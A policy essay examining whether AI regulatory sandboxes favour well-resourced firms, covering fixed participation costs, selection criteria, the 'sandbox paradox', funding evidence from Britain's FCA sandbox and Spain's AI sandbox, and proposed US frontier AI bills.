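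Another weakness is that the developer pays its own evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A fund that all frontier developers paid into could both choose and pay the evaluators. It could also charge developers according to revenue, so that a new developer would pay less than an established one.

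Secrecy may matter more than money. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so other researchers need to see and debate the evidence. They cannot see much of the evidence behind METR's report on Anthropic. If that becomes normal, only the evaluators and the companies they examined will know which tests worked.

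On balance, the richest developers can bear the burden of the current arrangements, and the advantage they gain could outlast it. That advantage would be smaller if evaluators published their full methods, including tests that found nothing, even where a company redacts the results.

### The American frontier bills

Congress could replace some of these private agreements with law. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of the proposals had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

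The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is nearly the opposite of Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which treats an agency's failure to answer on time as consent.

With government evaluators, companies would no longer choose their own assessors. Secrecy might remain a problem, because officials also have to protect trade secrets, and a report that only the government can read would do little for other developers or researchers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have negotiated are the most likely template for what the government asks of other companies.

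## How could a sandbox favour well-resourced firms, and what would prevent it?

A sandbox could favour companies with money, lawyers and technical staff in five main ways, even if the authority is unbiased. Taking part costs about the same whatever a company's size, and good testing is expensive. Authorities may prefer applicants who look ready. Participants may receive advice or regulatory relief that their rivals lack, and they may influence later standards.

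### The fixed cost of taking part

Much of the work in a sandbox hardly depends on the size of the company. Every company has to write the application, agree on the plan, prepare the documents and answer the authority's questions. Suppose this work costs €80,000, made up of €48,000 for two engineers for three months, €14,000 for a product manager's time and €18,000 for a lawyer.

| | Small company | Large company |
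|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €1 million | €1 billion |
| Staff time and advice | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Share of revenue | 8% | 0.008% |
| Share if only the large company also pays a €20,000 fee | 8% | 0.01% |

Free entry doesn't remove this cost, because the €80,000 goes to the company's own employees and its lawyer. Charging only the large company an entry fee therefore barely changes the comparison between the two.

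Sceptics cited by The Regulatory Review doubt that smaller companies have the legal expertise to get through the application and the supervision that follows. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025) warns that a lack of resources can limit what companies, particularly start-ups, achieve in a sandbox. CIPL is a law firm's think tank, and its report draws on interviews with regulators and participants.

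But share of revenue may be the wrong measure. Every company that sells a high-risk system has to comply with the AI Act, so the €80,000 should be compared with what the company would otherwise have spent on compliance. If the small company would have paid a consultant €100,000 for equally good answers, the sandbox saves it €20,000. The large company already employs lawyers and might save only €30,000, in which case it would lose €50,000 by taking part.

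This is a good objection, but it assumes that the small company gets a place and can wait for the savings. Spain's pilot selected 12 projects from 44 applications by Ahern's count, or 41 by the Spanish agency's. If each of the 44 had cost €10,000 to prepare, the applicants would have spent about €37,000 per place, and 32 of the applications would have been unsuccessful. A small company may also have no engineers left to keep its product running while two work on the sandbox. The large company can reuse what it learns, and if the lessons apply to ten of its products, its cost falls to €8,000 per product.

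Overall, the fixed cost is a real disadvantage for small companies, though a smaller one than the gap between 8% and 0.008% suggests.

The obvious remedy is to ask firms for less work, especially before admission. Utah already asks for a short proposal before the long one, so it can turn away an unsuitable applicant before much work has gone into the application. The CybeRights Center note recommends a single point of contact, with other authorities joining only when a project needs them. Otherwise, a company with one lawyer might have to meet with four regulators.

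Many companies don't need a sandbox. According to CIPL, Britain's data protection regulator answers novel questions from innovators within 15 working days, and the proposed Dutch sandbox would let companies raise questions in writing when a full project isn't suitable. Ahern cites a World Bank finding that innovation hubs, which offer this kind of informal help, can reach far more small firms than sandboxes, and sooner. The Portuguese company could ask such a service what counts as human oversight, but it would still need someone else to red-team its ranking tool.

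### Choosing the companies that look ready

Most sandboxes have few places, and authorities don't want to spend six months on a product that never works. Ahern reports the OECD's view that sandboxes are generally most useful at technology readiness levels 7 to 9, the top three steps of a scale that runs from a basic idea to a product proven in use. Reaching these levels usually takes money. CIPL found that sandboxes generally require participants to have the knowledge and resources to complete the project.

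This seems reasonable, because nobody can learn much from red-teaming software that barely runs, and a company that goes bankrupt halfway through leaves the authority with incomplete results. Ahern thinks that promising but immature AI systems belong in a laboratory or a testbed. Having a finished product also doesn't prove that a firm is wealthy, since two people can now build a working chatbot on someone else's model in a few weeks.

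A sandbox can favour well-resourced firms when an authority confuses the readiness of the product with the strength of the company. Whether the ranking tool can process 400 CVs without crashing is much more relevant than whether its maker can produce a five-year financial forecast. Criteria such as "economic viability" in the Commission's draft make this confusion more likely, and a company that can afford a consultant to improve its application will do better on them.

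One solution is to treat readiness as a pass-or-fail condition and then use other criteria to choose among the applicants who pass. A company would get no extra credit for being more polished than the test requires. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?* recommends favouring systems that are highly novel, raise significant legal uncertainty and benefit society. None of these criteria measures wealth directly, but how they are defined matters. Spain's first call gave 20% of the marks to innovation or technical complexity, according to Ahern, and marks for complexity could easily favour a system built by a large engineering team over a simple product that raises a more useful question.

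The authority could also adapt the sandbox to each company's stage of development, an option the European Parliamentary Research Service attributes to Novelli and colleagues. An early-stage company might get three weeks of advice on product design, while a company close to launch gets technical tests. This would let in companies that can't yet afford a finished product, but the authority would have to run two programmes.

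### Is it fair to put small companies first?

The AI Act addresses unequal access mainly by giving SMEs priority. Spain's sandbox decree also favours start-ups and SMEs in selection, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on the Act.

Some people think this is unfair to everyone else. In *EU's AI Regulatory Sandboxes Need Fixing*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, while the Act was still a draft, Grady argued that if the EU wants as much AI innovation as possible, the size of the business behind it shouldn't matter. Grady said that keeping large companies out would slow their work, harm consumers and make the EU less competitive, and also wanted sandboxes to admit companies from outside the EU.

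A safety argument on the same side seems stronger. A hiring tool that ranks ten million applicants a year can do far more damage than one that ranks ten thousand, and its maker is more likely to be a large company. If the authority can examine only one, it will protect more people by examining the widely used tool.

The priority doesn't restrict sandboxes to small businesses, although Grady describes it as if it did. It makes no difference when a sandbox has spare places. But if 30 eligible SMEs apply for ten places, an authority that applies the priority strictly will admit no large companies, so the complaint could be right in practice. The Act also requires authorities to allow "broad and equal access" and keep up with demand, as Ahern notes. Authorities can meet both requirements only if they have enough places.

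The argument for giving small firms priority is that public help should go where it makes a difference. A large company can pay a law firm to explain the Act, and a company with 30 employees often can't. This argument is convincing for a sandbox that mainly gives advice, but less convincing for one that mainly examines products for faults, because the benefit then goes to the people affected by the product, whatever the size of the company that made it.

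The priority also fails to help some firms with few resources, since it can put a start-up with $200 million from investors ahead of a software supplier with 300 employees and no testing budget. An authority could reduce this problem by having applicants state, on a short additional form, how much money they have raised and whether they employ their own lawyers and testers.

### Paying for testers, data and computing power

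A company that can pay for more testing can leave the same sandbox with more extensive evidence. Suppose two makers of ranking tools each hire an external tester at €1,200 a day. One can afford five days, for €6,000, and has its tool tested for two harms in one language. The other pays €48,000 for 40 days and has its tool tested for ten harms in six languages. An employer who compares the exit reports will reasonably have more confidence in the second company, even if the first company's tool is just as safe.

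Data can be harder to get than testers. The CybeRights Center note points out that robust, representative and fair datasets remain scarce in several sectors. A job platform with millions of past applications can check them for signs of discrimination, if data protection law allows it. A new company has to buy or borrow data, or create synthetic CVs, which may not resemble real ones. Computing power is a further cost. Covenance had to pay to run its own model in the EUSAiR pilot.

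A defender of sandboxes could reply that they don't cause any of this, because testing costs money outside a sandbox too, and a company has to show that its product complies whether or not it takes part. A sandbox that lends out equipment narrows the gap between large and small firms. Ahern suggests that sandboxes could give start-ups computing power and synthetic data. CIPL reports that Singapore offered financial assistance in its generative AI sandbox, whose first round was aimed at SMEs, and that the Canton of Zurich's AI hub gives unique access to data.

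This reply seems mostly right. But a sandbox with no shared resources can still make matters slightly worse, because it officially documents evidence that only some companies could afford to produce.

An authority could prevent this by paying for the same basic tests for every participant in a given field. For ranking tools, these might cover hidden instructions, parental leave and each language the product supports. Companies could buy further tests, which the exit report would list separately. Readers could then compare the basic results without assuming that a product is safer because its maker paid for more tests.

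### The sandbox paradox

Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020), look at what a sandbox does to the companies outside it. They were writing about financial products, but their argument applies just as well to AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. A sandbox has to offer participants something valuable, such as relief from a rule, or nobody will find it worthwhile.
2. The regulator gives this benefit only to the companies it admits.
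3. In a competitive market, a benefit that makes business cheaper or quicker for one company hurts the rivals that don't get it.
4. So relief that was meant to help new companies enter the market can become a privilege for a few of them, at the expense of competition and eventually of consumers.

The paradox is that the obvious way to remove the privilege is to remove the benefit, and the sandbox is then useless.

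In Knight and Mitchell's example, one company gets a limited licence to test its product while a rival has to obtain a full licence. The first company can build up customers and a reputation while the rival is still paying lawyers to help it get licensed. If the rival is an established bank, giving the newcomer this advantage may be the purpose of the sandbox. The advantage is more worrying if the rival is also new but was refused entry because the regulator considered its product too ordinary. They doubt that regulators are well equipped to judge what is innovative, and a strict test of innovation could shut out any company that wasn't first with an idea.

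Besides relief, participants may get "informal steers" from regulators on what the law means, while a company outside the sandbox has to hire a law firm and still can't be sure of the answer. Investors may treat admission as a sign of official approval. Enforcement staff may come to think of participants as "good" companies and others as "bad" ones, and so treat similar conduct differently.

These advantages can also build on each other, since a company that attracts investment because it was in the sandbox can spend the money on winning the next privilege. Participants also have a reason to lobby for keeping the sandbox small, because a privilege is worth more when fewer companies have it.

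Knight and Mitchell think that whether sandboxes do more harm than good depends on their design. In 2020, they had little data on how often any of this happened.

Their argument alone also doesn't show that well-resourced companies benefit, since the privilege goes to whoever is admitted. If Utah gave its waivers only to start-ups with no money, those start-ups would have the privilege. The paradox favours well-resourced companies only if they are more likely to be admitted or can do more with a head start. Both seem plausible. During a 12-month waiver, a company with a sales team can sign up customers in every Utah town, which a company of three people can't do.

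Participants accept obligations in return for relief, such as reports, user limits and access for inspectors, so one could see the relief as a fair exchange. Knight and Mitchell find this "not entirely satisfying", because a company that acts in good faith outside the sandbox doesn't deserve a heavier punishment than one that does so inside it. They are right about punishment, but the argument works better for waivers like Doctronic's, where doctors' reviews and monthly reports help make it tolerable to relax the rule.

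Their remedies are to admit more companies and to share what the regulator learns. To widen admission, a regulator can define innovation broadly, explain its rejections and let companies appeal or apply again. It can also count a competitor's earlier admission in the next applicant's favour, as Utah's older sandbox for financial products did. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let industry groups help their members get in. This can help many companies at once, but few groups include every competitor, so the privilege may just move from one company to one group. Relief from the rules also tends to depend on the details of a product, which a group application may not be able to supply.

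The regulator should publish its findings promptly, leaving out trade secrets, so that any free legal advice its officials give in the sandbox reaches the whole market. Knight and Mitchell thought existing reports, such as the FCA's, contained too little legal analysis to be much use for this. They preferred the model of the no-action letter, in which an American agency tells a company that it won't act against a particular plan, often giving its legal reasoning. The letter formally protects only the company that receives it, but others read it to work out their own legal position.

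They also recommend that companies stay in a sandbox no longer than is needed to answer the regulatory question. By this standard, the ten years of waivers possible under Cruz's SANDBOX Act look very hard to justify.

### Why companies might stay away

Ahern has almost the opposite worry, that the EU's sandboxes may offer too little to attract anyone. They can't relax the law for most participants, and completing one doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that it will get by following the harmonised standards.

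Taking part also has risks. A company may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to an authority that also deals with its competitors, and the authority may discover that the company is far from ready. CIPL says companies also fear bad publicity and losing a lead over their rivals, whereas Knight and Mitchell expect participants to gain one. Whether participants gain or lose a lead probably depends on the programme. Doctronic's waiver let it start renewing prescriptions early, but a European company could spend six months in a sandbox while a competitor launches without entering one.

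Well-resourced companies can afford alternatives to a sandbox. Ahern notes that they can run their own real-world tests under a separate procedure in the Act, pay a private provider for a "sandbox as a service" that no regulator supervises, or rely on their lawyers and go straight to the conformity assessment. Ahern has heard anecdotally from people who advise on the Act that larger companies may prefer this last route because a sandbox could lengthen the process and duplicate work. But for a start-up without the necessary expertise, working from the standards alone can be expensive.

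If Ahern is right, European sandboxes could fill up with companies that can't afford anything else. That would be good for access, but the authorities would learn less because they would see few of the most widely used systems. The richest companies would also keep the advantage of being able to enter a sandbox that offers them something valuable and avoid one that mainly offers scrutiny, which no list of participants would show.

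Most ways of making sandboxes more attractive bring other problems. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a presumption of conformity on exit would help speed up the assessment. It would attract applicants, but it would also recreate the sandbox paradox, since rivals without a place would have to prove compliance that participants were presumed to have. And if the testing was inadequate, the presumption would protect an unsafe product. Under Luxembourg's milder plan, the sandbox would give an "assurance of compliance" and the notified bodies would make the final decision.

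Ahern also suggests requiring participants to insure themselves against harm to third parties. This would protect the public and reduce participants' fear of liability, but the premium would be one more fixed cost. A premium of €10,000 would take another 1% of the small company's revenue. The authority could avoid this by buying one policy for all its participants.

Strict confidentiality is the simplest way to reassure firms taking part. The Spanish sandbox's rules promise to keep participants' business plans, trade secrets and data permanently confidential. But an authority that promises more secrecy can share less with companies outside the sandbox.

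### Influence over the standards that follow

A sandbox can affect companies that never apply to it. Suppose an authority admits ten makers of hiring software, and eight of them have their own red teams. The authority sees those eight run thousands of attacks every month without difficulty, concludes that this is feasible and recommends it in guidance. A standards committee later adopts the recommendation. Nobody has lobbied, and the requirement may be a good one. But if the testing costs €150,000 a year, that is 15% of revenue for a company with sales of €1 million and 0.015% for one with sales of €1 billion.

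This could matter more than the cost of taking part. A company can stay out of a sandbox, but if it doesn't follow the harmonised standard, it loses the presumption of conformity and has to prove compliance another way, which may cost even more.

Some participants might also push for such a standard deliberately, since a company that already has a red team loses little by telling the authority that every company should have one. Knight and Mitchell cite the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to obtain regulation that benefits them, including rules that slow the growth of new competitors.

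The main reason for doubt is that large companies don't need a sandbox to influence standards. They can send engineers to committee meetings for years, and there is little sign so far that sandbox findings have shaped the European drafts. A sandbox might even reduce large companies' advantage. A company with 30 employees can't spare someone for two years of meetings, but it might spend three months showing an authority that a requirement doesn't work for a product like its own. This can only have an effect if the company gets a place in the sandbox and the authority passes the finding on.

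*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* points out that the AI Act says SMEs should be encouraged to join standard-setting, but encouragement doesn't cover the cost of staff time. A more practical step would be for authorities to try out each proposed requirement on at least one company without its own testing team and publish how many days the work took. They could also state how many of the participants behind a recommendation had such a team. If eight out of ten did, readers would know to ask whether the other two could cope.

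Small companies should meet the same safety standard as large ones. An applicant who is rejected because of a discriminatory ranking tool is harmed just as much if the tool's maker has only 30 employees. A better way to help small companies is to make the tests cheaper.

### What the remedies would cost

Most of these remedies take money or staff that many authorities don't have. *Innovating Together*, a European Commission policy brief (Cederlund, Thabit Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), accepts that inclusive sandboxes may need more resources but argues that they deliver greater value. That may well be true for society as a whole, but an authority with few staff still has to choose what to do first.

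The most direct answer to the sandbox paradox is to give the same relief to every company in the same position. Australia came close to this from December 2016 to September 2020, when financial technology companies could test certain products without a licence if they notified the regulator and met fixed conditions. These included limiting the number of customers, having enough resources to compensate them and making certain disclosures. Nobody selected the companies, so the scheme could favour some over others only if its conditions suited them better.

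The drawback is that the risk grows with the number of companies. If Utah had given 40 companies the same waiver as Doctronic on the original terms, the first phase would have involved 10,000 patients instead of 250, and the state would have had 40 sets of monthly reports to read. Australia has been more selective since September 2020. Products must now pass tests of innovation and public benefit, and officials have 30 days to block a company that doesn't qualify. General relief seems suitable for low-risk products with simple conditions. For software that prescribes drugs, it would be safer to start with a few companies and open the waiver to others once the first results are available.

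Publishing findings costs much less. CIPL reports that Norway's data protection authority publishes a detailed exit report on every project in its sandbox. In the EU, a company can refuse publication of the full report, so the appliedAI Institute for Europe wants authorities to admit only companies that agree to publication of the key findings. It also wants one EU template for all exit reports. The entry condition would probably deter some of the companies that Ahern describes, especially those with the most valuable secrets. That loss seems acceptable if the condition covers only the legal reasoning, the types of test and the main results, not the code or data. Participants would still have a head start, because others learn the answer only when the project ends. The authority could shorten the delay by publishing its answer to a general legal question as soon as it has one.

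Open test tools are also good value, because once built they cost almost nothing to share. StrongREJECT, for example, is free for both a start-up and Google. But a company still needs someone who can choose the right tool and interpret the result, and someone has to update the tool as attackers find new methods. An authority would also need some tests that developers haven't seen.

Subsidised testing does more for companies without expertise, since it pays for people as well as software. It could also make testers more independent of the companies. The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities could do much of this testing. But it is expensive. Outside tests worth €20,000 for each of 100 companies would cost €2 million, and without a check on the companies' funding, some of that money would go to start-ups that could easily have paid for the tests themselves.

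Reserving places for companies with few resources costs almost nothing, but on its own it helps the least. A company with a reserved place still has to find the €80,000, and it may drop out halfway after taking the place of an applicant that would have finished. Reserved places are therefore only worth having together with money or practical help.

Joint sandboxes would let small countries share specialists, and a company could get one answer that all of them accept. CIPL suggests that each country could also specialise, for instance in healthcare or finance. But it warns that sandboxes with several regulators can take longer and become a barrier to entry, and that specialisation could lead governments to favour national interests. The Portuguese company might also have to explain Portuguese employment law, in English, to another country's authority. Cross-border sandboxes need an agreement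 on who is responsible for what, according to the Council recommendation reported by The Brussels Times.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe suggests a simpler way to share the work: admitting companies with the same problem in batches. An authority could admit eight makers of hiring software together and explain human oversight to all of them at once. It would have to discuss each product's weaknesses separately, because the companies compete with each other.

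Suppose an authority has €400,000 a year to spend on making access fairer. It could pay the full €80,000 for each of five small companies, buy €20,000 of outside testing for each of 20 companies, or employ four advisers at €100,000 each. If each question took two days, the advisers could answer more than 400 a year. They would help the most companies, particularly if they published their answers. But they wouldn't find hidden faults in products, so the authority should keep part of the money for testing the products that could do the most harm.

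## What does the evidence show about who gets in and who gains?

Most of the evidence on who benefits from sandboxes comes from finance, because financial sandboxes are older and researchers can follow their participants through annual accounts and investment deals. There is much less data on AI sandboxes, and some of it is contradictory.

### Funding after entry

The FCA's sandbox in Britain is the best-measured programme. In its first five rounds, from 2016 to 2019, 375 firms applied and the FCA accepted 118. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) examined whether participants found it easier to raise money afterwards. They used investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019 in PitchBook, a commercial database. After excluding firms with incomplete records and those that belonged to large or listed groups, such as Lloyds and HSBC, they had a sample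 of 56 firms.

Firms that get into a sandbox may already be better than other start-ups, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Cornelli and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing firms that had entered with firms that were accepted later. Suppose the FCA accepted one company in November 2016 and another in July 2018. During 2017, only the first had been in the sandbox. If its funding rose that year and the second company's didn't, the sandbox is a plausible explanation.

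By this method, entering the sandbox increased the amount raised by about 15%, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. If quarters were independent, the chance of raising money at least once in two years would rise from about 40% to 54%.

The results were almost the same when the researchers compared 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, against 60% of the others. Allen cites another study, by Goo and Heo, that also found sandboxes help financial start-ups attract venture capital.

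The 50% figure, for the chance of raising any money, seems more reliable than the 15% figure, for the amount raised. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, the method adds one to every amount before taking logs. The size of the 15% figure therefore depends partly on whether amounts are in dollars, thousands or millions. The choice of unit doesn't affect the 50% figure.

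### Do smaller companies gain more?

Cornelli and colleagues found that the increase in funding was concentrated among younger firms and mostly disappeared for those at least four years old. The increase was also about half as large for firms whose chief executive had a law degree or experience of financial law.

These results count against the charge that sandboxes mainly help well-resourced firms. Firms led by a lawyer gained less than other firms, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on having lawyers. They probably gained less because they didn't need the free advice that the FCA's case officers gave.

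Cornelli and colleagues also report that small firms gained and large ones did not, but "large" means the few firms affiliated with listed companies. Two of those had raised large amounts before they entered the sandbox, which could explain the difference. The comparison provides very little evidence on whether a company with 10 employees gains more than one with 100.

More importantly, all of these firms had been admitted. The sandbox could help its youngest participants most and still turn away young companies that couldn't afford to write a good application. The FCA doesn't publish the names of rejected firms, so outsiders can't check how they differed from the 118 that got in.

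### A stamp of approval

Investors may also treat admission as a sign that the regulator approves of the company. The company would then gain from being chosen, even if it learned nothing in the sandbox and its product was no better.

The timing fits this explanation. Funding was already higher in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished. The effect peaked in the third quarter and faded after about two years.

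Cornelli and colleagues accept that a stamp of approval may explain part of the rise in funding, but they think the sandbox also gives investors real information, because the regulator supervises the firm and talks to it throughout the test. As evidence, they point out that funding rose more from foreign investors and from those who had never invested in the firm before, who presumably knew the least about it. But investors who know little about a firm are also the most likely to rely on a stamp of approval, so this pattern fits both explanations.

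Companies can use admission to a sandbox to promote their products. Veridas, whose software checks the age of people buying tobacco from vending machines, advertised that its application to Spain's AI sandbox had scored 78.85 points, the second-highest in the country. The score partly measured how innovative or complex the system was and how much impact it might have. A customer could easily mistake it for a measure of how well the software works.

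Who gets into a sandbox matters more when taking part is seen as a sign of the regulator's approval, because the regulator can share its advice with every firm, but its approval would no longer set firms apart if they all had it.

### Stronger before they entered

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five rounds but asked how much of the difference between sandbox companies and others was there from the start.

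The comparison included only companies that were no more than seven years old when they entered a sandbox. Each was paired with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry, founded in the same year. This gave 46 pairs with annual accounts and 38 pairs with fundraising data.

| Average | Similar start-ups outside | Sandbox companies before entry | Sandbox companies after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
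| Employees | 11 | 19 | 25 |
| Total assets | £4.4 million | £2.2 million | £3.6 million |
| Liabilities | £0.9 million | £3.0 million | £3.5 million |
| Quarters in which they raised capital | 13% | 20% | 16% |

The companies that got into the FCA's sandbox already had more staff and raised money more often, which is the best available evidence that it attracted or selected relatively strong start-ups. But they didn't have significantly more assets, and they didn't raise larger amounts on average. The accounts also lacked employee numbers for about a third of company-years.

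Hellmann and colleagues found that start-ups in the sandbox did not improve significantly more after entry than those outside it. They conclude that the sandbox did more to select better companies than to speed up their growth.

This seems to contradict Cornelli and colleagues, but the samples are too small to be sure. When Hellmann and colleagues looked only at sandbox companies, the chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 1.4 percentage points after entry, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That result is compatible with the 3.1-point gain Cornelli and colleagues found, with no gain, and with a loss. In the same analysis, staff numbers rose by almost half after entry, though this could be due to chance.

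Together, the two studies suggest that the FCA's sandbox admitted start-ups that were stronger than average, which supports the charge of favouritism. They also suggest that, among the start-ups admitted, the younger ones and those without legal expertise probably gained the most, which counts against the charge.

### Companies outside the sandbox

According to the sandbox paradox, described in the previous section, a benefit for participants will hurt their rivals. Hellmann and colleagues tested something close to this by looking at start-ups that never entered the sandbox but were in the same industries as those that did.

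The researchers counted how many new high-growth companies appeared in each of 23 industries in every quarter from 2015 to 2020. When one more company from an industry entered the sandbox, about 10% more new companies appeared in that industry two quarters later, and about 6% more three quarters later. In data on 18 industries, about 4% more companies raised capital a year after a sandbox entry.

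One possible reason is imitation. The first regulated platform for equity crowdfunding, which lets the public buy shares in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms knew that the regulator would probably accept the same solution, so they benefited from the first platform's work even though they were outside the sandbox.

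The evidence for these spillovers is encouraging but not very strong. Of ten estimates covering the quarter of entry and the following year, only three were statistically significant, one of them barely. The FCA might also have chosen companies from industries that were about to grow anyway, although the researchers found no significant increase in the year before a company entered, which is some evidence against this.

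The study also counted only high-growth start-ups, such as those that had received investment. It would have missed a company with five employees and no investors that lost its customers to a sandbox participant. The industry as a whole can grow while some of its poorest companies do worse.

It's also uncertain how far this evidence applies to AI. The FCA's sandbox led towards an authorisation that many financial firms need to operate. An AI sandbox in the EU provides no such permission, so investors may care less about it. A waiver in Utah might matter more to them.

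### The cross-border trial

Companies that want to sell in several countries find sandboxes harder to use. In 2019, the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, ran a pilot meant to let firms test a product in more than one country at once. It chose eight of 44 applicants, but none produced a testing plan that satisfied regulators in every country involved, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

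The network tried again in October 2020 with 23 regulators. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) reports 38 applications. Nine firms got as far as writing a testing plan, and two ran a live test.

The regulators had cut the paperwork from as many as 17 applications for some firms in the pilot to a single form in the second attempt. But a firm still had to meet the separate entry criteria of every country it chose, and some had chosen more than a dozen. Some regulators also required a firm to be authorised already or to have an authorised local partner, which several applicants didn't have.

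These conditions favour companies with contacts and legal staff in several countries. But the figures don't show whether the firms that dropped out were poorer, and many had applied to too many places or with ideas that weren't ready. The two that reached live tests, Bedrock AI and BR-AG, made tools that regulators could use. One looked for signs of trouble in company disclosures, and the other was a template for sustainability reporting. The regulators had their own reasons to want these tests to succeed, which probably helped.

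Allen notes that there had been no further round by 2025. This is a warning for joint AI sandboxes in the EU, although they have the big advantage that the AI Act is the same law in every member state, whereas the financial regulators each applied their own.

### Who gets into AI sandboxes?

Places in AI sandboxes are scarcer than they were in the FCA's:

| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted | What happened next | Large organisations accepted |
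|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox, first five rounds | 375 | 118 | 31% | 41 of the first 50 ran tests | At least 8 |
| Spain's AI sandbox | 44 | 12 | 27% | 11 completed it | At least 2 |
| AI Airlock, pilot | 40 | 5 | 13% | 4 finished | At least 1 |
| AI Airlock, second phase | 51 | 7 | 14% | 3 ran tests, 4 had only a workshop | At least 1 |

Large organisations took at least four of the 24 places (17%) in the AI programmes: Airbus and Adevinta in Spain, and Philips and NHS England in the Airlock. This is not evidence that large companies dominate, but it doesn't rule out favouritism. If large organisations made up only 5% of applicants, for example, their share of places would be more than three times their share of applications.

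Other programmes are harder to compare. EUSAiR's limit of 90 use cases doesn't show how many companies took part or how large they were. Some of the 17 organisations in Singapore's pilot were probably fairly large, judging by products such as the airport assistant and the bank's chatbot.

Utah's early agreements were with companies such as ElizaChat and Doctronic. In October 2026, the state also signed agreements with two big health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, and with other companies, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). In Norway, a researcher could start from the published exit reports and look up each participant's size and funding.

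### How Spain chose

Spain has been unusually open about its selection. The final decision, *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025), lists the 12 accepted systems and the 29 refused ones, with the reason for each refusal. Counts of the applications differ between 44 and 41 mostly because the ministry received 44 but only 41 reached the final decision. One of the missing three seems to be a duplicate, because the same company's hiring tool appears under another number.

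The main reasons for refusal were:

- The system wasn't high-risk under the rules, in nine cases.
- It didn't reach the minimum score for innovation or technological complexity, in eight cases.
- It passed every threshold but wasn't among the two best in its sector, also in eight cases.

Of the other four, three had too low a total score and one came from a company that already had a place. The ministry found only two systems too immature, and both had other problems. Applicants were therefore much more likely to fail because their product was simple than because it was unfinished. This partly supports the worry that marks for complexity favour companies with large engineering teams, but a low score could also mean that the product was ordinary.

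The limit of two systems per sector strongly affected who got in. Shakers, which matches freelancers with projects, got in with 54 points, although eight rejected systems had scored higher. These included one from the bank Banco de Sabadell with 57 points and one from the Galician health service with 67. Airbus scored 63 and had no eligible competitor in its sector, machinery.

In the employment category, Shakers and Adevinta won the places. Adevinta's system ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs, so it does the same work as the Portuguese company's tool. Tinámica, which had software for selecting CVs, scored 51 points and passed every threshold. It would have won a place if Adevinta had not applied. But Adevinta's tool probably affects far more jobseekers, so admitting it was a reasonable choice for safety.

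At least three applicants were large companies or belonged to one: Airbus, Adevinta and Sabadell. Two of the three got in, compared with 10 of the other 38. The gap is large, but with so few large companies it could be due to chance. If the ministry had drawn 12 of the 41 applications at random, at least two of these three would have got in about 20% of the time.

The evidence on paperwork is better. In February 2025 the ministry sent back 22 of the 44 applications because documents were missing or needed correcting (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). Airbus and Adevinta each had to correct four documents, so having lawyers didn't guarantee an application without mistakes. Companies had ten working days to fix the problems, and nine of the 12 applicants eventually selected were among those 22. Letting applicants correct their mistakes takes very little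 effort and keeps paperwork errors from shutting them out.

### Large companies and well-funded start-ups

The Spanish figures on company size are confusing. In April 2025, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025) announced that up to 18 SMEs and six start-ups would attend the first meeting. At the end of the project, the ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) attributed the 44 applications to the same numbers of SMEs and start-ups, plus a French company. That makes 25 organisations, and the statement doesn't explain the other 19 applications. Neither statement gives both the number of SMEs that applied and the number that got in, so their acceptance rate can't be calculated.

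Besides the two companies from large groups, the winners include a research foundation and nine other companies, with products such as facial recognition, credit scoring and a system that phones patients to check on them. The ministry's decision doesn't list their staff numbers or funds raised.

Without this information, it is impossible to tell whether Spain admitted mostly ordinary small businesses or well-funded start-ups. The FCA's participants, for example, averaged 19 employees before they entered, so a count of SMEs would have put them in the same category as similar start-ups. Yet they had almost twice as many staff as those start-ups and raised money in one of every five quarters.

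Governments also can't offer a place to every small company that wants one if sandboxes cost anything like Spain's. The Spanish project cost about €4.3 million, or roughly €360,000 for each system selected. Part of that paid for guidelines that everyone can use, so the places themselves cost less.

### What small companies say

The surveys of small companies mostly cover what they expect from AI sandboxes, since few have been in one. For *Supporting Small and Medium Enterprises in AI Development*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Kaakkurivaara (2025) used two questionnaires, from autumn 2024 and spring 2025, to ask companies about the challenges of developing AI, how useful different sandbox services would be, where they expected to save time, and whether they planned to use a sandbox to check their compliance.

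Kaakkurivaara concludes that sandboxes could help SMEs navigate the rules, test their products safely and communicate better with regulators. This suggests that small companies would welcome the help, but most national sandboxes hadn't opened yet. Interest expressed in a questionnaire may not lead to applications, which could take weeks of work.

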